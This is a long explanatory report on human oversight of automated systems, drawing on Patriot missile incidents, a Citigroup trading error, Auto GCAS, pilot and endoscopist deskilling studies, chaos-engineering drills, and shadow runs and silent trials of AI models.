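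That training suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft.

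After a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, commanders wanted a person to check each target before the system fired, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Radar interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule relied on a person's decision to prevent mistaken launches, but it also made it possible for that person to launch a missile by accident.

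The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He complains that "positive human control" has often meant little more than someone sitting at the console, and he warned the army about these problems in 1992. More control can also delay firing too long. After the second shooting, the US Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission before firing, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. The Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused any damage.

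### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a London trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order for $444 billion, over 7,600 times too large. The trader reviewed the order before sending it. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a data feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

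A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all at three seconds each would have taken more than half an hour. The software allowed the trader to override warnings without scrolling down, and the trader overrode those that could be overridden. The Bank of England found that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the software showed them in the same list as the rest. A second pop-up showed that about $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

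Automatic controls contained most of the error. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, and other controls suspended a further $163 billion after trading began. Citigroup's human monitors did much worse. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, escalated none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When European share prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. Another team e-mailed that desk about the problem, but not until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

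A Citigroup trader noticed a mistaken order at 09:07, 11 minutes after sending it, and needed another three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Noticing the error took most of the time, even though the bank's systems had produced hundreds of alerts.

One limit on the total value of an order would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk did not get one until 11 days after the incident. Automatic limits also need upkeep. Citigroup relaxed another control in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, so that it suspended trading in a share after a 15% price move instead of 5%. Nobody reviewed that setting until after the incident, during which the control suspended only eight orders.

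### A machine that waits for the last moment

In Tempe, Kuwait and London, people failed to correct a machine or a mistake in time. By contrast, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) steps in when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the air force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The computer keeps predicting the path of an automatic pull-up, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control when that path would only just clear the ground.

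A simplified calculation shows why a machine can afford to wait so long. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive follows roughly the arc of a circle. If its speed is *v*, its net acceleration in the pull-up is *a* and its dive angle is *θ*, the height it loses is:

*h* = (*v*² / *a*) × (1 − cos *θ*)

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 300 metres of height in a pull-up with an acceleration of four times gravity. A pilot who took 2.7 seconds to respond to a warning would lose another 380 metres before starting the pull-up, so the warning would have to come at about 680 metres. Fighter pilots sometimes dive steeply on purpose, and many would still have the aircraft under control at that height. A system designed around human reaction time would therefore give more false alarms, and pilots might learn to ignore it or switch it off.

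Uber's engineers were also trying to avoid false alarms, but they made the car wait after it had recognised an emergency, whereas Auto GCAS waits before it identifies one and then acts immediately.

The system entered service on F-16s in 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September of that year (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). One of the pilots was unconscious (Jackman 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*), so no training or warning would have helped.

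The laboratory also estimates that three quarters of F-16 deaths happen when pilots fly into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. However, the laboratory is promoting its own technology, and counting a "save" requires a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. Still, saving 12 pilots is a strong record for a safeguard that acts without human approval.

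Auto GCAS has an easier task than a Patriot battery. The ground is mapped and doesn't move, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. An unnecessary missile launch can kill a friendly crew within seconds. The success of Auto GCAS is good evidence for automatic intervention when a computer can measure the danger and a mistaken intervention does little harm, but much weaker evidence for letting a machine decide what to shoot at.

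### What people can do at each time scale

If a person would have **under a second** to step in, only a limit set in advance can be relied on. The fastest average time in the driving studies was 0.69 seconds, and that covers only the driver's first movement.

**With a few seconds to act**, a person can help if they are already paying attention, the danger is obvious and the response is simple, such as braking. Some people will still be too late, and a distracted person probably needs seven to ten seconds to take over well. An operator can be a useful backup but should not be the main protection, as Uber's operator was. A few seconds do not help if a single irreversible action causes the harm, as at PocketOS.

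When people have minutes to step in, they have time to act but may not have time to check whether the machine is right. A crew with one minute needs the relevant information already in front of it and a rule for what to do when unsure. With ten minutes or more, a person can often diagnose a fault if a clear alarm reaches someone whose job is to answer it. Even so, limiting the size of an order is safer than relying on a trader to read every warning in a long list.

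**Hours.** Reaction time hardly matters any more. What Knight lacked before the market opened was a person responsible for reading the warning e-mails.

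## Do drills keep people able to take over?

Drills are supposed to keep people from forgetting how to take over, since having enough time to do it is no use if they have forgotten how. In the studies so far, people who practise an emergency usually handle it well when it happens as practised, but they often struggle when the same emergency looks different.

### How a drill works

The organiser of a drill first chooses a fault to simulate. A brokerage that wanted to avoid a collapse like Knight Capital's might choose an order router that keeps sending orders it has already filled. The organiser then decides whether to warn the staff. An announced drill teaches them the procedure, while an unannounced one also tests whether they notice the fault. The organiser could inject the fault by feeding runaway orders into a copy of the trading system that is disconnected from the exchange.

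An observer records when someone spots the fault, when someone decides to stop the router and when the orders cease, say after 4, 9 and 10 minutes. The observer also records errors, such as trying to repair the code while orders are still going out. In the debrief, the staff realise that they spent most of the five minutes before the decision looking for a manager who could authorise a shutdown. The firm changes its rule so that anyone on the desk can order one, then repeats the drill with another crew and a slightly different fault. If the decision now takes one minute, the whole response takes 6 minutes instead of 10.

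The most useful score is the one from the first attempt. Crews improve with repetition, like the drivers who were faster on their second take-over, so a crew's best time after an afternoon of practice overstates how fast it would be in a real fault. Skill also fades between drills. If a crew drills every six months, and its success rate falls steadily from 90% just after one drill to 50% just before the next, it will handle an average of 70% of faults that occur at random times. Drilling every three months would raise the average to 80%, assuming that each drill restores the crew to 90%.

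In a *tabletop exercise*, people sit together and talk through what they would do. This is cheap and can quickly reveal that two people each think the other is in charge, but it can't show how fast anyone would really act.

In a *simulator session*, people work at realistic controls while a computer simulates a fault. The American radio station WYSO (2011) carried a report from a session for the crew of a nuclear plant owned by the power company Entergy. The training room copied the real control room down to the books on the shelves and the position of the trash cans. A pump failed, and while the crew were checking its backup, many more alarms went off.

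In a *live exercise*, people switch off the real system's automation and run the system themselves. This can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as an expired password or a sticking valve, but mistakes have real consequences.

### What pilots lose and what they keep

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a navigation computer.

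The pilots could still handle the aircraft, though only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot, the automatic throttle or the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer). When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or flight director, they went off course on one of 48 assigned courses.

Partial automation caused more trouble than none in one phase of flight. After abandoning a landing, the pilots strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only 2 of 32 when they flew from the basic instruments. A drill that switches everything off at once would not reveal this problem.

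The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and working out which instrument was wrong. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer, and when an instrument failed, the experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings that would normally have identified the faulty one.

| Task | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
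| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a lagging altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| Keep clear of a stall with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

None of the 16 pilots practised navigating by radio beacon, and only one completed the navigation test without an error. In the instrument tests, the pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but had difficulty with what to do next. When the altimeter lagged, five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted from their altitude.

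The false airspeed readings resembled those on Air France Flight 447. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as the crew of that flight should have done, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

Seven pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other pilots in any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest this training may have covered only a few familiar faults.

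Attention seemed to matter too. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. Some pilots may also simply be less attentive, with or without a computer.

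An important weakness of the study is that it tested its 16 volunteers only once. Without earlier scores, nobody can tell how much these pilots had forgotten and how much they had never been good at. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that fills part of this gap. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots to proficiency and testing them again after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls surprisingly well, but their grasp of procedures and position had become significantly worse. If other jobs are similar, operators should spend most of their drill time on diagnosis and less on the controls.

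### Doctors with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, comparing those from roughly the three months before an AI system was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

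This result is troubling for people who favour drills because these doctors had plenty of practice. They performed 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI, far more manual work than any drill programme would give them. If the AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. More practice might not fix that, although regular feedback on how many adenomas they find could help.

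There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the extra workload could explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

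The examinations *with* AI add to the doubt. In these, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced, although similar systems raised detection by about 8 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have got worse and the AI made up for part of the decline.

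A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss.

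Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary, since the doctors in their Norwegian trial had stopped using AI by the final phase. But the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish study is more relevant to emergency planning, because a hospital whose AI suddenly fails is in much the same position as the Polish centres on their days without AI. However, the Norwegian trial was better designed to separate the effect of AI from that of a change in workload.

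### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist who also led the study of manual flying, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams had earlier tested emergency training. In their 2013 experiment, 18 working 747 pilots faced simulated emergencies such as an engine failure, a stall and a sudden change in the wind. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met before.

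Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills don't teach people to recognise an emergency, because they already know which one is coming. Even people who know the right response may not carry it out. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes one simulator scenario in which fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the stall procedure they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped.

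In 2018 Dutch researchers published a trial of a better way to train. They divided 20 airline pilots, mostly at random, into two groups of ten. Both groups practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator that handled like a light twin-propeller aircraft. One group knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers kept changing the wind and the order and timing of the failures.

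All 20 pilots then took off from an unfamiliar airport with a short runway. One engine lost most of its power, and later the rudder became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots with predictable training lost control in the air.

A gap this large is unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.002), but its true size is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, and two out of ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The test also came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

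The pilots with unpredictable training took longer to identify rudder failures during practice. A training manager who judged the programmes by how smoothly the drills went would probably have chosen the less effective one.

The trial was less encouraging about faults the pilots had not practised at all. Before the main test, they faced an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. Pilots with unpredictable training took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were comparable, and it was too small to rule out a benefit. Still, it offers little support for Bainbridge's hope that general strategies carry over to faults nobody rehearsed. Varied practice seems to help people recognise new versions of a fault they know, but there is much less evidence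 that it prepares them for a different fault.

Pilots who regularly deal with unusual faults seem to react faster. In an experiment with 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed readings, while airline pilots took 43. Practice alone may not close this gap, because employers choose test pilots partly for their ability.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

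The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that inadequate operator training contributed significantly to the seriousness of the accident. The training did not put enough emphasis on the principles of reactor safety, although the plant's programme met the official standard and its candidates scored above the national average in their licensing examinations and operating tests. The commission also blamed the regulator for setting a shallow standard.

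An NRC history of the training rules quotes the commission's conclusion that even senior operators were unprepared for "something as confusing as the circumstances in which they found themselves". Like Casner's pilots, the operators could pass a test on the emergencies they knew. Their high scores gave the owner and the regulator reason to believe the crew was ready.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a study of training simulators in June 1980. According to its action plan, it issued a guide in April 1981 with new requirements to correct the simulators' weaknesses. In *Nuclear Worker Training*, the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the process that led to the later training rules as slow and cumbersome, but judges that the rules made plants safer.

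It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from simulators. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists many other changes, including at least two resident inspectors at each site, immediate reporting of serious events and an operations centre staffed around the clock. No one held these constant while changing the training, so the safety record of American reactors is weak evidence for any particular kind of drill.

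Simulators made it easier to measure how crews perform. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 24 groups of operators from three utilities work through ten exercises in a simulated control room, while a computer recorded their response times and errors. Measurements like these can be used directly in a time budget, but even if all 24 groups had passed an exercise, the result would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

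It is hard to check whether operators' response times in a simulator match those in a real accident. An early review for an American standard on operator actions found very few response times from real plant emergencies.

### Breaking computer systems on purpose

Large internet companies can run live exercises more often than nuclear plants can, because they have spare servers and can usually reverse a change quickly. Google has held company-wide disaster-recovery tests since 2006. Staged events have included an earthquake that cuts off the California headquarters. This forces staff in other offices to take over and shows whether they have the necessary access and instructions.

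Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. A larger exercise, Chaos Kong, simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud, on which Netflix runs. When one of Amazon's regions failed in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption and credited these exercises.

Netflix's experience is better evidence for testing software than for training people. Its engineers know that any server may disappear, so they design services that keep running without anyone's help. Chaos Kong also tests people, who have to move traffic to another region and watch the result.

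Meta, then called Facebook, held "storm" drills in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. On 4 October 2021 it faced a bigger outage. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. An automatic audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

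When the servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, they withdrew themselves from the internet, as designed. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours.

The engineers could not fix the problem remotely because the failure had also cut their normal access and broken many of their internal tools. The company sent people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

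The drills helped once the network was back. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and turning everything on at once could have overloaded the electrical equipment or crashed the services again. Engineers had practised bringing a region back gradually, and they restored the services without another major failure. But Meta had never rehearsed the loss of the whole network between its data centres, so nobody had practised recovering without the usual tools.

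A drill on a regional failure could not have exposed this dependence, because the tools would still have been running elsewhere. Organisers should therefore disable some of the tools responders plan to use, including the chat system, the monitoring screen and remote access. A firm that plans to shut down a rogue AI agent from a console should also practise doing so without it. Meta's audit tool also needed testing, for example with a harmless command it was supposed to reject.

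### Running a plant without its AI

A 2026 proposal would require a chemical plant to prove that its staff can run it safely for 72 hours without AI before the plant comes to depend on AI. AI systems in such plants typically recommend temperatures and pressures, filter alarms and predict breakdowns, while separate safety systems shut equipment down if it becomes dangerous. Some AI systems also control equipment. In one field test, an AI controlled a unit at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days.

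The plant would set clear triggers for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable control or an operator's suspicion that its advice doesn't match what they see. The operator at the console could switch it off without waiting for a specialist. The staff would then stabilise the unit within a target time, perhaps 30 minutes. Managers would record how long it took, how many errors people made and what share of the staff had taken part. For a while afterwards, the AI would only give advice, so that people could compare its recommendations with their own decisions.

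The proposal describes an imaginary exercise with a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The staff expect to stabilise it in 15 to 30 minutes, but need considerably longer because the display that summarised its safety limits is gone. A junior operator realises that he has seen the column run without the optimiser only in training slides. The story is plausible but isn't evidence, and the proposal acknowledges that nobody has measured such a loss of skill across the chemical industry.

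That gap is a good reason to run the test. The cost will be modest if experienced crews can easily manage without AI, and if they can't, plants are better off learning this on a planned day, when they can switch the AI back on.

The 72-hour figure looks more like a convenient round number than the result of a calculation. A plant should choose a period based on how long an outage could last and whether it could shut down instead. Three days cover nine eight-hour shifts, so the test would involve several crews, but it would be a single trial of one kind of outage. In the NRC's terms, a pass would show that running without AI is feasible, but the plant would need repeated tests to show that doing so is reliable.

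Some systems have no sensible manual fallback. An unconscious pilot cannot take over from Auto GCAS, and Knight had no need to send millions of orders by hand. Exercises for such systems should test whether people can stop safely or continue with a reduced service.

### Cost, rehearsal and risk

Drills take staff away from their work, and simulators are expensive. Whether this is worth it depends on how much the drills improve a crew's chances. Suppose drills cost a plant $80,000 a year, and each year it faces a 1% chance of a fault that will cost $50 million if the crew fails. The drills pay for themselves if they cut the crew's chance of failing by at least 16 percentage points:

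0.01 × $50,000,000 × 0.16 = $80,000

If the fault would cost only $500,000, even a perfect drill could not justify its cost. Few organisations know how much their drills reduce failures, which is another reason to record the results. Making existing drills less predictable may improve them with little extra training time, since the two groups in the Dutch trial spent about the same time flying.

A live exercise can also harm the people the system serves. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did without it. Many of these growths would never have become dangerous, but a hospital still needs a better reason for AI-free days than a general wish to keep doctors in practice. It could have doctors train on recorded examinations with known adenomas, and save live exercises for checking that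 the clinic can keep working when the AI fails.

People can also learn to perform well in drills without getting better at real emergencies, as Three Mile Island and the 747 experiment suggest. Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping the scenario secret, choosing the crew on the day and judging people on a new version of the fault. But punishing people for a poor result would give them a reason to find out the scenario beforehand or hide their errors. It would be better to use the first results to find weaknesses, then fix them and test again.

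The most serious objection to live tests is their risk. The Chernobyl disaster, which began during a safety test, is an extreme example. Google had a much milder accident when its engineers wanted to find out which services had hidden dependencies on a test database. They blocked access to one database out of about a hundred, and within minutes people inside and outside the company could no longer use important systems. The engineers stopped the exercise, but their first attempt to reverse the change failed, and restoring access by another method took about an hour.

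The exercise revealed the hidden dependencies while engineers were watching and knew what had caused the failure. Their mistake was never testing how to reverse the change. Google has since required teams to test this before they begin a large exercise of this kind.

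## Does a shadow run predict live performance?

A live exercise is risky because it disturbs a system while people depend on it. A shadow run avoids that risk because the new system's decisions have no effect. It is a good test of whether the system can cope with real inputs, but a weaker guide to what will happen once its decisions take effect. It also usually can't last long enough to prove that serious failures are rare.

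### How a shadow run works

Suppose a brokerage wants a program to block mistaken orders, a job its traders do now. Its engineers send the program a copy of every order when the trader sees it, with exactly the same information. They disconnect the program from the real trading system, then test this by having the program block a harmless test order and confirming that the order still goes through.

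For each order, the engineers log both decisions, how long each one took and which version of the software was running. They then sort the disagreements by whether the program blocked an order that the trader passed, passed one that the trader blocked, or blocked a bad order too late. Experienced traders from another desk judge each disagreement without knowing which decision was the program's. They should also judge a sample of the orders on which trader and program agreed, because both can be wrong. Real mistakes are rare, so the engineers seed errors into the program's copy of the data.

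The firm should choose its pass mark before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to explain away bad ones. It might decide to launch the program if the program catches at least 95% of the seeded errors and blocks fewer than one in 1,000 good orders. It might also decide to withdraw the program, before or after launch, if the program ever lets through a mistaken order above $100 million.

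A program that passes its shadow run usually gets a small share of the live work, which grows if the results stay good. If a brokerage handles 100,000 orders a day and the program gets one in 500 wrong, giving it 1% of the orders would produce about two errors a day, compared with 200 after a full launch. But a small share can still do a lot of harm, as one faulty server did at Knight Capital, so the program needs a limit on how much money it can commit as well as on how many orders it handles.

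### A silent trial in Toronto

Medical researchers often call a shadow run a *silent trial*. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, known as SickKids, ran one for an AI model that examines ultrasound images of babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some of these kidneys recover without treatment, while others are obstructed and need surgery. Doctors may need years of repeat scans, and sometimes invasive tests, to tell them apart.

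*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored 0.90 on scans held back from the hospital's older data. This score is the chance that the model rates a random obstructed kidney as more suspicious than a random unobstructed one, so guessing would score 0.50. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients. The doctors treated these patients as usual and never saw the predictions.

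The score fell to 0.50. The model had labelled every kidney as obstructed, which was correct for 136 scans and wrong for the other 387.

The main problem was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, but the new scans were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new scans as JPEGs before running the model, its score rose to 0.85. They had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

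The team had used those scans to find the repair, so testing the repair on them would no longer have been fair. The team retrained the model on the old and new scans together and held a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 patients. This time the model scored 0.91.

The older data could not have revealed the fault, because the test images had the same format as the training images. Without a silent trial, doctors would have discovered it when the model began flagging every kidney.

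Even the repaired model might not be very useful. In the second trial it caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the others. Across 75 obstructed and 636 unobstructed scans, it gave about 73 correct warnings and 293 false ones, so only one warning in five was right. The trial could not show whether doctors using the model would order fewer invasive tests or learn to ignore it.

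Other hospitals' silent trials vary widely, and no formal guidelines exist for running them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a global review led by the university's researchers. Some of the trials reviewed used measures with little clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

Some research guides set out what a good shadow run should include. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* advises researchers to keep the model's outputs out of medical records and to compare its performance across groups of patients. It also advises testing the model on difficult images, such as scans badly distorted by metal, before letting it influence care.

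### When someone else is driving

In a shadow run, the new system's choices never change what happens next, so it keeps receiving situations that someone else's decisions have produced. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary queue 80 metres ahead. To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, it has to slow down at a rate of:

*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

With the car travelling at 20 metres per second and the queue 80 metres ahead, the shadow software would brake immediately, at 20² / (2 × 80) = 2.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle. The human driver waits two seconds, by which time the queue is 40 metres away and the car has to brake twice as hard. The log records the software's command for this harder braking too, although the software wouldn't have needed it if it had been in control. The log also can't show whether the car behind would have coped with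 the earlier braking, because its driver was reacting to what the human driver did.

A shadow run can also hide faults. Software might steer 20 centimetres too far to the right every second, but because the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, the log would never show an error above 20 centimetres. If the software were driving and failed to correct itself, the car would be a metre off course after five seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors and the ability to recover from them among the things such tests cannot measure.

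Researchers who study automated driving can check how much this matters by comparing open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an *open-loop* test, the software plans a path from recorded data but can't affect what comes next. In a *closed-loop* test, it drives a simulated car. A shadow run is an open-loop test on live data.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for systems that had taken both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In a group of seven, systems that planned paths closer to the human driver's did not reliably drive better in the simulator. UniAD, whose paths were the closest, had the second-worst driving score. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a simple program matched the best open-loop results using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

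A different open-loop score predicted driving much better. It was based on whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with simulator performance was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the systems identically. But eight systems is a small sample, and some ranked differently in the two tests. SafeDrive, for example, came third in the open-loop test but fifth in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found weaker correlations, from 0.66 for basic perception down to 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

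These results suggest that a company should score its shadow software more on the danger its plans would create than on how closely it copies the driver. Shadow runs may also be more useful for comparing versions of one system than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models grew, but this relationship did not hold across different designs. All of this evidence comes from simulators, so it is weaker evidence about real roads.

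Tesla has used shadow mode on a large scale. It told California's vehicle regulator in a letter that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing self-driving features in the background, which let it compare the features with what drivers did. Tesla said it could use data from "billions of miles" of driving. Automotive Testing Technology International printed long passages from the letter in 2018, but they don't include how often the software disagreed with drivers or which was right.

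Tesla's evidence for European approval of its supervised self-driving system is much more detailed, but concerns live driving. Tesla's *Article 39* summarises eight studies, none of which the company describes as a shadow run. Several compare collisions or emergency braking with the system on and off. Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to switch the system on, which could bias the comparison. A letter to the federal safety regulator, published by Senator Markey's office, calls the analysis behind Tesla's public safety claims weak and misleading. Outsiders cannot use any of these documents to check whether Tesla's shadow results predicted its live results.

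### Agreement with a mistaken human

A system that agrees with the people it will replace may be copying their mistakes. Suppose people make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and get 900 right. Program A gets 950 right, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, so it agrees with them on about 860 decisions. Program B copies every human decision, so it agrees with them on all 1,000 but gets only 900 right.

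| | Agrees with people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 860 | 950 |
| Program B | 1,000 | 900 |

A firm that chose the program that agreed with people more often would pick the worse one. Blind judges could correct this by examining the 140 cases in which Program A and the people disagreed. They would find the program right in 95 and the people right in 45. They would miss the five cases that both got wrong unless they also sampled cases in which the program and the people agreed.

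Two different driving decisions can also both be right. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalise software for a sensible manoeuvre because the human driver chose another one.

Sometimes nobody can establish whether a prediction was right. At SickKids, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered on its own, a prediction of obstruction still counted as correct. Live use could worsen the problem, because surgeons who see a warning may be more likely to operate, which would make the warning look correct.

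*AI as an intervention* recommends using off-policy evaluation as well as silent trials. Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under different ones. It needs cases in which people made the choice that the machine would have made, so it is of little use for evaluating a machine that does something new.

### Rockets that decide when to destroy themselves

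A rocket that strays off course can kill people on the ground, so launch ranges need a way to destroy it or shut down its engines. For decades, an officer on the ground watched the tracking data and decided whether to send the command. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer had about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide.

An autonomous flight safety system makes this decision on board the rocket. It works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, then checks it against rules staff loaded before launch. In *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, Parker (2019) estimates that removing the officer saves three to five seconds. A rocket moving at two kilometres per second travels six to ten kilometres in that time.

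Engineers spent years flying early versions that could not destroy anything. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes a test on a small research rocket in New Mexico in April 2006. One processor had ordinary rules, and the other had three extra rules that a normal flight would break. The extra rules were a form of seeded error that let engineers test whether the system would issue a destruct command without sending a rocket off course. The first processor correctly did nothing, and the second issued three destruct commands as planned. One of the two navigation receivers lost its signal at lift-off and did not recover it until the flight was over.

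A test on SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket in March 2007 exposed more serious faults. A navigation error caused one processor to incorrectly register the end of the first stage's burn and the ignition of the second stage. The system's configuration also used the time since second-stage ignition instead of the time since launch. As a result, the two processors issued destruct commands at different times. NASA planned to use motion sensors to detect the burn's end and the ignition in future.

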